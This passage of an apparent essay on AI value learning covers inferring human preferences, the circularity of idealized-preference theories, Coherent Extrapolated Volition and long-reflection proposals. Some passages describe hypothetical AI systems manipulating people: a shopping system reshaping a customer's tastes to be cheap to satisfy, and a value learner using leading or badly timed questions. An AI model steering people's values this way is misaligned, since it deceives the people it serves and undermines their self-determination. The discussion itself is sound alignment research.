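On the third explanation, she has made two errors, and the advice depends on how many we correct. If we correct only her belief, she will avoid the bleach she wants and go to the tap. If we also correct how she chooses, she will drink from the glass.

Telling her what the glass contains may not settle whether the second explanation is right. If she puts it down, she presumably didn't want bleach, but she might have wanted bleach only as long as nobody had told her it was bleach. This would be a very strange desire, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's model the reward for an action can depend on the person's situation, which includes what she has heard.

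Economists can explain mistakes away in the same way. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone betting on a coin flip. The first bet pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the second pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. If the coin is fair, the first bet is better whatever her attitude to risk, since each bet gives her an even chance of $120 and the first pays $5 more otherwise. But after seeing three heads in a row, she takes the second bet. She seems to believe that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

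An economist determined to treat her as rational could instead say that she likes betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, call such preferences "wacky" and rule them out by assuming that how much she likes money doesn't depend on the coin. They can then infer her beliefs from her bets and use those beliefs to work out what else she wants. Suppose that after three heads she can choose between two offers. The first gives her four apples if the next flip is heads and four oranges if it is tails. The second gives her five oranges if it is heads and five apples if it is tails. She takes the first, although it has less fruit. If she expects tails, she must prefer four oranges to five apples.

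A learner could infer much less without the assumption. But the assumption is about what she values, and her bets can't confirm it. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that a theory in which people are perfectly rational but have unusual preferences can always match the predictions of a theory in which they make mistakes. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it is more plausible and also applies to new cases.

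### Treating information as an input

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that we can inform someone without first separating her values from her errors. Her policy already includes drinking from a glass of bleach if nobody has told her what is in it, and going to the tap if somebody has. If her good is what she would choose once she knew what was in the glass, we can read it from her policy.

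This avoids the problem of choosing a decomposition. Every decomposition has to fit the woman's policy, so they all predict what she would actually do when given new information. The three explanations in the lunch table gave different advice only because we replaced the way she chose instead of giving her information.

Yudkowsky's comment describes both this approach and the one that separates values from beliefs. In this approach, we could add true knowledge to a model of how a person decides, run the model for longer, and let it learn more about itself. *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the utility of a possible world as how good its author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". This judgement is something the person would say or do, so we don't have to find a utility function inside her.

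Several of the philosophers' definitions fit this approach. Without using a reward function, we can ask what a person would want after Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, or, following Railton, what an informed version of her would want her actual self to want.

In practice, nobody knows a person's complete policy, so a learner would have to predict how she would respond to facts she has never heard. The prediction could be wrong, but we can often check it by telling her the facts. We can't check a claim about her reward function this way, because every reward function fits whatever she does.

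The reply therefore answers the circularity charge against a theory that idealizes only by giving people specified information. It leaves open what information to give them, and what to do about people who would still choose badly.

### Informing and manipulating

A person's policy includes how she would respond to propaganda, drugs and brain surgery as well as to facts. We need a way to tell which of these responses show what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the difference between advertisements that inform people and those that manipulate them. They say that a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her actions have high regret by that function.

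For example, suppose a woman with a broken bicycle would have it repaired after seeing an advertisement for a workshop, but would buy a new one after seeing an advertisement full of champion cyclists. If she values the repair at 5 and the new bicycle at 2, the cyclist advertisement leaves her 3 worse off. If the values are reversed, the workshop advertisement does. By this definition, we have to know her reward function before we can tell which advertisement manipulated her. So we can't use the definition to choose the information that is supposed to reveal her values.

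The definition also gives odd results even when we know her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system that fails to make someone perfectly rational would count as overriding her preferences, because she will do worse than she could have. But a system that took over all her decisions might not count as overriding her preferences if it chose well. They concede that their model leaves out "mental integrity" and self-determination.

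A simpler test is whether the information is true. We can often apply it without knowing what the person values, and it rules out lies and hypnosis. But it doesn't rule out Carlsmith's novel, which contains no falsehoods, and it doesn't determine whether to describe the hermit's life or the host's life last.

Questions can also influence people without containing anything false. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes how a system that learns values by asking questions could manipulate the answers by asking people when they are tired, choosing whom to ask, using ambiguous words, or asking leading questions. If it asks Alice at noon whether she would like a doughnut, she will probably say yes. If it asks her that evening whether she wishes she had gone to the café, she may also say yes, and both answers are part of her policy.

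A system may have an incentive to change what people want. Suppose a shopping system is 99 per cent confident that a customer's present tastes are her real values, but allows a 1 per cent chance that her real values would include any new taste it gave her. If it leaves her alone, it expects to provide 10 units of value. Persuading her to love something it can supply very cheaply would provide 200 units if the new taste is part of her real values and 9 if it isn't. The expected value of persuading her is therefore 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91 units, which is more than the 10 from leaving her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we should expect this kind of result, because the system can choose a taste that is easy to satisfy.

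Experience is a harder case than questions or advertisements, because it can inform and distort at once. Yudkowsky points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea. Addiction would teach him what the craving is like, but he doesn't want his addicted self's enthusiasm to count as a reason to give him heroin now. He would prefer an advisor who judged that future by his present values. That rule is reasonable for heroin, but it would also prevent someone who had no wish for children from discovering that she loved being a parent.

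Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which experienced heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Some had recently had a dose, and others needed one. Both groups knew the drug well and were choosing for the same future situation, but those who had recently had a dose would pay significantly less. So even people with long experience of a craving can misjudge it when they aren't feeling it. Giving them more facts about the drug can't fix this, and we have to decide which state to ask them in.

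### What counts as reasoning well

Information can correct some errors of reasoning. If someone shows the traveller that forty minutes of walking and a queue won't fit into the time before his train leaves, he will set out earlier. His policy already includes this response, so we don't need to replace his planner. A calculator, a reminder or more time to think can also correct errors without replacing it.

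But the man who avoids the dentist knows everything relevant and still doesn't go. If no information or reflection would get him to go, a theory that relies on information alone implies that staying away is good for him. Brandt accepted results like this for desires that survived cognitive psychotherapy. Harsanyi's stricter definition avoids some of these results, but applying it requires knowing what a better reasoner than the man would be like.

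The most familiar standard of good reasoning is to maximize expected utility, but any behaviour meets this standard for some reward function, as the first degenerate pair shows. The man who avoids the dentist perfectly maximizes a reward function that gives 1 to staying at home. So we can't use this standard to show that he is making an error unless we also restrict what he could value.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges expected utility theory as a standard for both people and AI systems. It argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. If a person's love of her country and her love of her family are incommensurable, forcing her to put a number on each would distort her values rather than correct an error.

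A designer could also look for the standard in the person's own views about how to decide. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* proposes formally defining a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would reach if it made "more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". These decisions are about what to value and how to decide, so the definition could give the smoker's wish to quit priority over his craving. But a commenter asks how we could tell which changes distort someone's values, and what those values are if they are separate from the utility function. Also, someone who has absorbed a harsh view of pleasure may wish she enjoyed food less, and it isn't obvious that this wish should have priority over her enjoyment.

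We could instead look inside a person to see how she makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites in this situation, but she calls in both.

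If she were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50 per cent. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50 per cent. The code would tell us what she wanted, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented it. Brains have no such labels, so we would have to work out which of their states represent what.

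In a comment under a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asks whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guesses that Armstrong would say it would help only if we also had a function that took the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Looking inside the brain still gives us evidence that behaviour doesn't. It could show, for example, that the poker player was paying attention to the cards and not to Bob. But we would be relying on ideas about what makes something a belief or a desire.

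Yudkowsky also expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy. He doubts that we could get a coherent utility function from such a model just by changing one part and running it forward, or by supposing that the person knew everything. Skalse and Abate think that a complete account of how people's preferences relate to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and artificial intelligence.

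### Idealization as a normative assumption

Idealization therefore still requires a normative assumption. When we treat what someone would choose after learning the facts as good for her, we assume that she would then be pursuing her values and not working against them. Someone who always picks what she values least would still do so when fully informed. We don't take this possibility seriously, but observing someone's behaviour can't rule it out.

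A subjectivist could reply that this possibility makes no sense. If a person's good just is what she would choose when informed, she can't have hidden values that her informed choices always frustrate. The definition is consistent, and it isn't circular if we can describe the information and the process of reflection without mentioning her good. But the claim that this definition is right is a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't infer what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

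The charge of circularity is more damaging to a theory that defines a person's good as what she would choose without error and then counts as an error whatever leads her away from her good. A theorist can avoid this by listing specific errors, such as false beliefs, arithmetic mistakes and choosing more impulsively as a reward gets closer. The list would give definite answers, but someone has to decide what goes on it. Evans and colleagues made such a decision when they treated impulsive discounting as a bias.

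No theory of error can avoid this if it relies on behaviour alone, because the first theorem applies whatever errors the theory includes. Even the theory that people never make errors needs further assumptions. In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who always chooses cake over a painful death, but who would be happiest if death were her only option. She is perfectly rational, and her happiness depends on which options she has as well as on which she takes. If we offer her a choice between having both options and having only death, she can still avoid death, so she does. Her choices never reveal that she would be happier if she couldn't avoid it.

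We might instead take the assumption from biology. Some researchers explain biases as good uses of limited mental resources in the environments where humans evolved. If we knew what human decision-making evolved to achieve, we might be able to work out where it goes wrong today. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would treat what evolution selected for as people's own goals, which it certainly isn't. For example, a couple who use contraception aren't making a mistake merely because they will have fewer descendants.

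Since some normative assumption is unavoidable, it matters how controversial it is. Hardly anyone would deny that a person's liking for money doesn't depend on a coin, or that the woman with the glass doesn't want bleach. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when others are being irrational. They infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and they hope that a few simple ones would allow a learner to infer the rest from data. People agree much less about whether Joe should have the fruit or the cake, so it would be more controversial for a learner to assume that he really wanted the fruit.

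## Extrapolated volition as a target for AI systems

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes that a powerful machine should predict what people would want if they knew more and had developed further in ways they favour, and should act where those wishes agree. Its designers should not try to settle people's disagreements themselves, and a few undisputed assumptions would not tell the machine what to do about all of them. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but it starts by idealizing each person, so it faces many of the same difficulties as the theories of Rawls and Railton.

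In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition, in a special sense of the word, is to have box B. This volition is easy to work out because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would otherwise be almost exactly like the real one. Knowing it doesn't settle how to help him, since a friend could advise him to ask for box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him open the wrong box and learn to choose more carefully.

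### What changes in each person

Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Fred's choice of box illustrates knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear were enough.

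The third change goes beyond information and logic. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but rationalizes the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded as he hopes, his earlier decision would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

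Sobel's appeal to accurate information couldn't justify removing Fred's hatred, since Fred may know exactly what killing Steve would be like. Yudkowsky relies instead on Fred's own wish to be a different sort of person. That makes the correction less alien to Fred, but it gives people's ideals great authority, and these can be as mistaken as their other desires. A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, replaces this appeal to ideals with greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, self-control, but concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

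The last change requires the machine to also predict how people would influence one another. A version of a person who made all her decisions alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what she would want after an ordinary life.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how much to trust an extrapolation of someone's wishes. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how much they conflict, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree with them once they were explained. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance, she would find them incomprehensible.

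Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life a friend should extrapolate someone's wishes only a short distance, because people predict one another badly and are too ready to interfere for someone else's good. For a machine, he suggested giving distant selves more power to warn than to instruct. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. He later doubted that such a rule should be built in from the start, since it could make a flawed first design hard to replace.

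### Why Yudkowsky prefers a procedure to a list

Yudkowsky's first objection to giving the machine a list of values is that any list would leave things out. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and even if programmers transferred ten of them perfectly, the machine would ignore the rest. For example, it might keep people safe by restricting their liberty.

The items on the list could also be wrong. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a machine to pursue glorious deaths in battle. They might have avoided this mistake by asking the machine to work out what they would want if they knew more. Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation procedure to be able to replace itself. The machine's first task would be to find out what procedure people would prefer, and they might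 prefer one that doesn't extrapolate anyone's wishes.

People who expect different answers can also agree on a procedure. In Arbital's example, two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Each would object to a machine programmed with the other's figure, and neither would accept a figure halfway between. But both might accept a machine that weighed the evidence. The comparison is imperfect, because the electron's mass doesn't depend on what the physicists think, while subjectivists hold that a person's good does depend on that person's attitudes.

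Choosing a procedure still requires value judgements. Arbital concedes that even phrases such as "know more" seem value-laden. One of Yudkowsky's correspondents suggested that the machine should follow the wisest people, and he replied that it would first need a way to recognize wisdom. Using the definition of wisdom that people would choose if they were wiser is circular, but the machine can work out what definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then use that definition in the next round of extrapolation.

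This removes the circularity but makes the result depend on where the process starts. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He says he would be content with any that made the world a good place to live.

### Finding out what is good for someone

To estimate what a person would want, the machine would use the method Yudkowsky suggested for the thirsty woman and rerun a model of her decisions with better beliefs. In his comment under the post by crazy88 and a co-author, he compares building the model to playing perfect chess, which is straightforward in principle with enough computing power. He expects the rest of the method to be harder, and it has the problem that values can't be separated from errors using behaviour alone.

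"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (Yudkowsky 2004) describes the ideal that the machine would estimate. We would insert new knowledge into a person's mind, have her think for a year, and see what she believed after fifty more years of growing up. The machine would only need to estimate the outcome without carrying out these steps, as an engineer can estimate a bridge's maximum load without breaking the bridge.

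crazy88 and the co-author conclude that extrapolation has a different job from an ideal-advisor theory. The theory says what it is for something to be good for a person, so it has to give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case. Extrapolation is a technique for finding out what is good for her, and it only has to be reasonably accurate. Some objections that would refute the definition might therefore leave the technique usable. A kitchen scale that reads five grams heavy couldn't define the gram, but it is good enough for baking bread.

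Extrapolation can be right or wrong about what is good for a person only if there is a fact about what is good for her, just as a scale can be five grams out only if there is a fact about what the flour weighs. For an objectivist, that fact is what is worth having, and the person's informed wishes are evidence of it. For a subjectivist who defines her good by her fully informed wishes, the fact exists only where those wishes are determinate. If half of her informed selves want solitude and half want company, a better estimate won't reveal which life is better for her.

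Yudkowsky treats extrapolation as more than a technique. Arbital presents a matching theory of what "right" means: when a person asks what is right, she is asking what an idealized version of herself would want. Yet in 2004 he wrote that the machine's output would have no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. The two positions are compatible if an ideal extrapolation defines what is right and a real machine only estimates it. But then approximation helps with the difficulty of computing the ideal without answering objections to the ideal itself.

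A rough estimate of people's extrapolated volition can still be valuable when the stakes are high and their idealized selves agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, however extrapolated, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. A machine could prevent people from being turned into paperclips without choosing their toppings. Similarly, it could protect the woman from illness and poverty without deciding whether she should live alone.

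Predictions are harder to check when they depart further from a person's current wishes. If the machine predicts that Fred will want box B, we can open the boxes and ask him. If it predicts a wish far from his current ones, he may reject the prediction even if it is correct. Yudkowsky imagines showing the United States of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and their disgust would not have been evidence that the country had gone wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could stop a disaster but might also veto an improvement.

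### Bargaining in the parliament

crazy88 and the co-author offer their parliament of extrapolated selves, who vote and trade, as one way to meet Sobel's objections. Trading helps with his complaint that a person's idealized selves give conflicting advice, and it helps in a way that voting alone doesn't.

Suppose a parliament has two members who disagree about where a woman should live and what work she should do. The invented numbers show how much each member would gain by getting their own way.

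| Member | Where to live | What work to do |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated from age 25 | The sea, by 8 | Teaching, by 1 |
| Extrapolated from age 60 | Home, by 2 | Nursing, by 6 |

If they toss a coin for each question, the younger member can expect 4.5 points and the older 4. If they agree that the woman will live by the sea and work as a nurse, the younger gets 8 and the older 6. Both do better by their own standards, so nobody has to compare the strength of their preferences. Doubling all the older member's numbers wouldn't change the bargain. But they can trade only if at least two questions matter differently to them. If both care only about where the woman lives, they have nothing to exchange.

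The outcome of bargaining also depends on what happens if the members fail to agree. In Nick Bostrom's original version of the model, each member then has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg objected that this gives far too much power to anyone who wants to do harm, and Yudkowsky agreed in a note added to Arbital in 2023.

The objection is easy to see in one person's parliament. Suppose 99 of a woman's 100 members would each give her a life they all value at 1. The hundredth despises her and would give her a life the others value at −100. If the members can't agree, and one chosen at random takes over, the other 99 can expect a value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to accept a life worth 0, so the hostile member can demand nearly everything in exchange for not ruining her life.

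We could make the woman's present life the fallback instead. The hostile member could then no longer make a threat, but any member who liked the present arrangement could block changes to it. Crisp's monk, for example, might stay in his monastery because one version of him had never imagined leaving.

The model avoids Sobel's objections about amnesia but does less to answer his worry that an advisor used to a splendid life would think the actual person better off dead. "Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" concedes that this worry may still stand. One reply draws on the finding in behavioural economics that people tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. An advisor who compares an ordinary life with her own may be reacting to the loss, so a system could first convert her reactions into values for the outcomes themselves. This would remove the bias, but the designer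 would have to decide beforehand that feelings about losses are errors.

### Seats and simulated people

Somebody also has to decide which versions of a person to include. Excluding those driven mad by their possible lives seems sensible, but it requires a standard of sanity, and a strict one might also exclude the versions who are mystics or obsessive artists.

Choosing when in a person's life to start the extrapolation is just as difficult. Yudkowsky doubts that a six-month-old's wishes, extrapolated by themselves, would lead to an adult human being. Parents expect an infant to grow into one, but the infant has no such plan. People with Alzheimer's disease raise a similar problem, because an extrapolation from their present minds might not include a wish to recover. Yudkowsky's solution is to count everyone else's extrapolated wishes too. That may be reasonable for a machine that serves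 humanity, but it makes the infant's future depend partly on what other people think a good life is.

Accurate simulation also raises a moral problem, which crazy88 and the co-author mention briefly. If the members are detailed enough, the system may be creating people to whom it has obligations. Suppose it simulates a thousand versions of a woman for forty years each. If they are conscious, it has created 40,000 years of experience to advise one person. Some of those lives may be miserable, and switching the members off after the vote might be a kind of killing.

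Yudkowsky replies that we imagine how our friends would react without creating new friends in our heads, so a machine might also predict people abstractly. He admits that ruling out conscious simulations could make predictions about individuals less accurate and might bias them, especially on the question of which simulations count as conscious. He hopes that predictions about large groups would still be usable. For instance, a machine might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposal under a perfect extrapolation, though such a prediction wouldn't help much in working out which career would be best for one woman.

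Sobel's claim that some lives can be judged only by living them makes the problem worse. If he is right, an abstract prediction has to supply a judgement that no member could form for herself. If a good enough prediction can do that without anyone living the life, Sobel's claim is less of a problem for a machine than for an advisor. But we would have no obvious way to check the prediction except by creating someone to live the life.

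### Defining the target by long reflection

Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving a machine a way to work out its goal instead of stating the goal directly. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal with mathematical precision. He believed his proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

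*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes the proposal as follows. We make a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The machine's utility function is whatever the modelled person finally writes down. We can define this function without being able to calculate it, just as we can define the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ without counting them. The machine would estimate the function as well as it could.

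Christiano's mechanism leaves the model of the person intact, gives her time to reflect and asks for her conclusion, whereas Yudkowsky's takes the model apart and replaces her beliefs. The outcome of Christiano's then depends on what centuries of reflection would do to her. An environment with no other people would be uncomfortably like Yudkowsky's padded cell, but if it contains friends and books, the designer has to choose them, and her conclusions may depend on that choice.

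Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a way to shorten the reflection to a few days. Suppose a woman wants to know whether she should emigrate. She can read, talk to friends, run experiments, and consult an oracle that instantly tells her what her considered judgement would be on any other question, such as whether she would miss her sister. Her considered judgement about missing her sister is whatever she would conclude after spending a few days on that question with the same oracle.

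Let J be the oracle, which answers every question, and let R(J) be the answers the woman would reach by using J. If R(J) = J, further reflection of this kind leaves the answers unchanged, and J represents her considered judgement. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a J exists, as long as its answers can be random.

A fixed point always exists, but it may not be unique or sensible. Suppose she asks the oracle the same question she is trying to answer, and it answers "yes" with probability p. If she always says the opposite, she says "yes" with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities match only when p is 0.5, so her considered judgement is a coin toss. If she always defers to the oracle, they match for every value of p, so the definition allows any answer.

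The method works best on questions that divide into smaller ones. To find out whether White can win a game of chess, she considers each of White's moves and asks the oracle whether White wins from the resulting position. By working back from checkmate, she could play perfectly without having to see the whole game at once. The method may also relax the requirement that one mind know everything, since each sitting covers only a small part of the problem. But the oracle's answers are computer files of up to a gigabyte, and if some knowledge requires experience, such as knowing what parenthood is like, a file of any length can't supply it.

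The essay acknowledges other weaknesses. A four-year-old who used this method to study economic policy would do no better than her first reaction, and adults may have similar limits that they can't see. The essay expresses the hope that they don't, because adults, unlike four-year-olds, know to ask how they should approach a question. Searching through every possible argument is also dangerous, because the search may find one that is extremely persuasive but wrong. The woman could first ask the oracle whether reading an answer would mislead her, but that reply might mislead her too.

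### Predicting considered judgements

The same essay explains how a machine with a very good predictor might approximate the woman's considered judgement. It would answer 99 per cent of questions by predicting what she would say. For about one question in a hundred, it would also ask her to spend a few days on a training question, with the machine itself as her oracle, and would add her answer to its records.

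The choice of training questions matters a great deal. If the machine picks them at random from all possible strings of text, nearly all will be gibberish. If only one in 100,000 makes sense, the machine could predict her replies correctly 99.999 per cent of the time and still be wrong about every question anyone would want to ask. The essay's solution is to have the machine predict which questions it will face and train on those.

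A language model is also a predictor, so people can ask it what someone would think after careful reflection. But a model trained only to continue text from the internet will produce whatever usually follows such a request. The internet contains very few accounts of what people concluded after decades of ideal reflection, so the answer will often be fiction or a guess. Training the model on people's ratings would make its answers more appealing to the raters, who have not done this reflection either.

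Developers could directly test a model's predictions about short periods of reflection. They could record people's opinions, have the model predict how each person's opinion would change, then give people the relevant facts and a week to think. The model would have to do better than guessing that nobody would change their mind. Success would be good evidence that the model can predict the results of brief reflection, but a week of thinking leaves people much the same, and the hardest cases are those in which a person would become quite different.

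### Whether preferences are the right target

These proposals improve on people's preferences but still target preferences, or judgements much like them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* identifies four assumptions behind this approach and notes that most AI alignment work makes at least two of them. One is that a machine serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible. Methods that learn from human feedback or demonstrations also assume that a reward or utility function is a good model of what people prefer.

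The paper's objection about incommensurable values also applies to extrapolated preferences. Someone who can't compare her country and her family on a single scale today may still be unable to after a century of thought. If the extrapolation has to produce a utility function, that function will include a trade-off between the two that she doesn't hold. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that human psychology doesn't work by utility functions, though he later wrote that any rational agent needs a coherent one.

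Arbital considers how a machine could help someone whose preferences don't fit any utility function. He prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The machine could offer him all three and see which he picks, or work out which he would enjoy most. It could predict what he would ask for once he understood that his preferences were circular, and use one of the other methods if his answer depended too much on how someone explained the problem to him. Or it could let him choose his own toppings and make sure that the pizza wasn't poisonous. But if he were a vegetarian, bringing him pepperoni because it would taste best wouldn't help him.

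The example supports the critics more than Arbital suggests. None of these ways of helping requires a complete ranking of his options, and the case of the vegetarian depends on a principle he holds, not a strong taste for vegetables. A system that recorded only how much he wanted each topping would miss this difference and might treat his principle as a preference that enough pepperoni could outweigh.

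One could reply that extrapolation already takes principles and ideals into account, since it gives Fred's hope to be free of hatred more weight than his hatred. A system could go further and help people pursue their aspirations instead of their immediate wants. But aspirations can conflict, and the system would need some reason to treat Fred's hope differently from the wish to enjoy food less, which comes from a harsh view of pleasure.

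Serving people's aspirations would also affect which aspirations they form. Yudkowsky thought a machine would harm people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. He feared that otherwise people might one day know no way to find out what they would conclude on reflection except to ask the machine.
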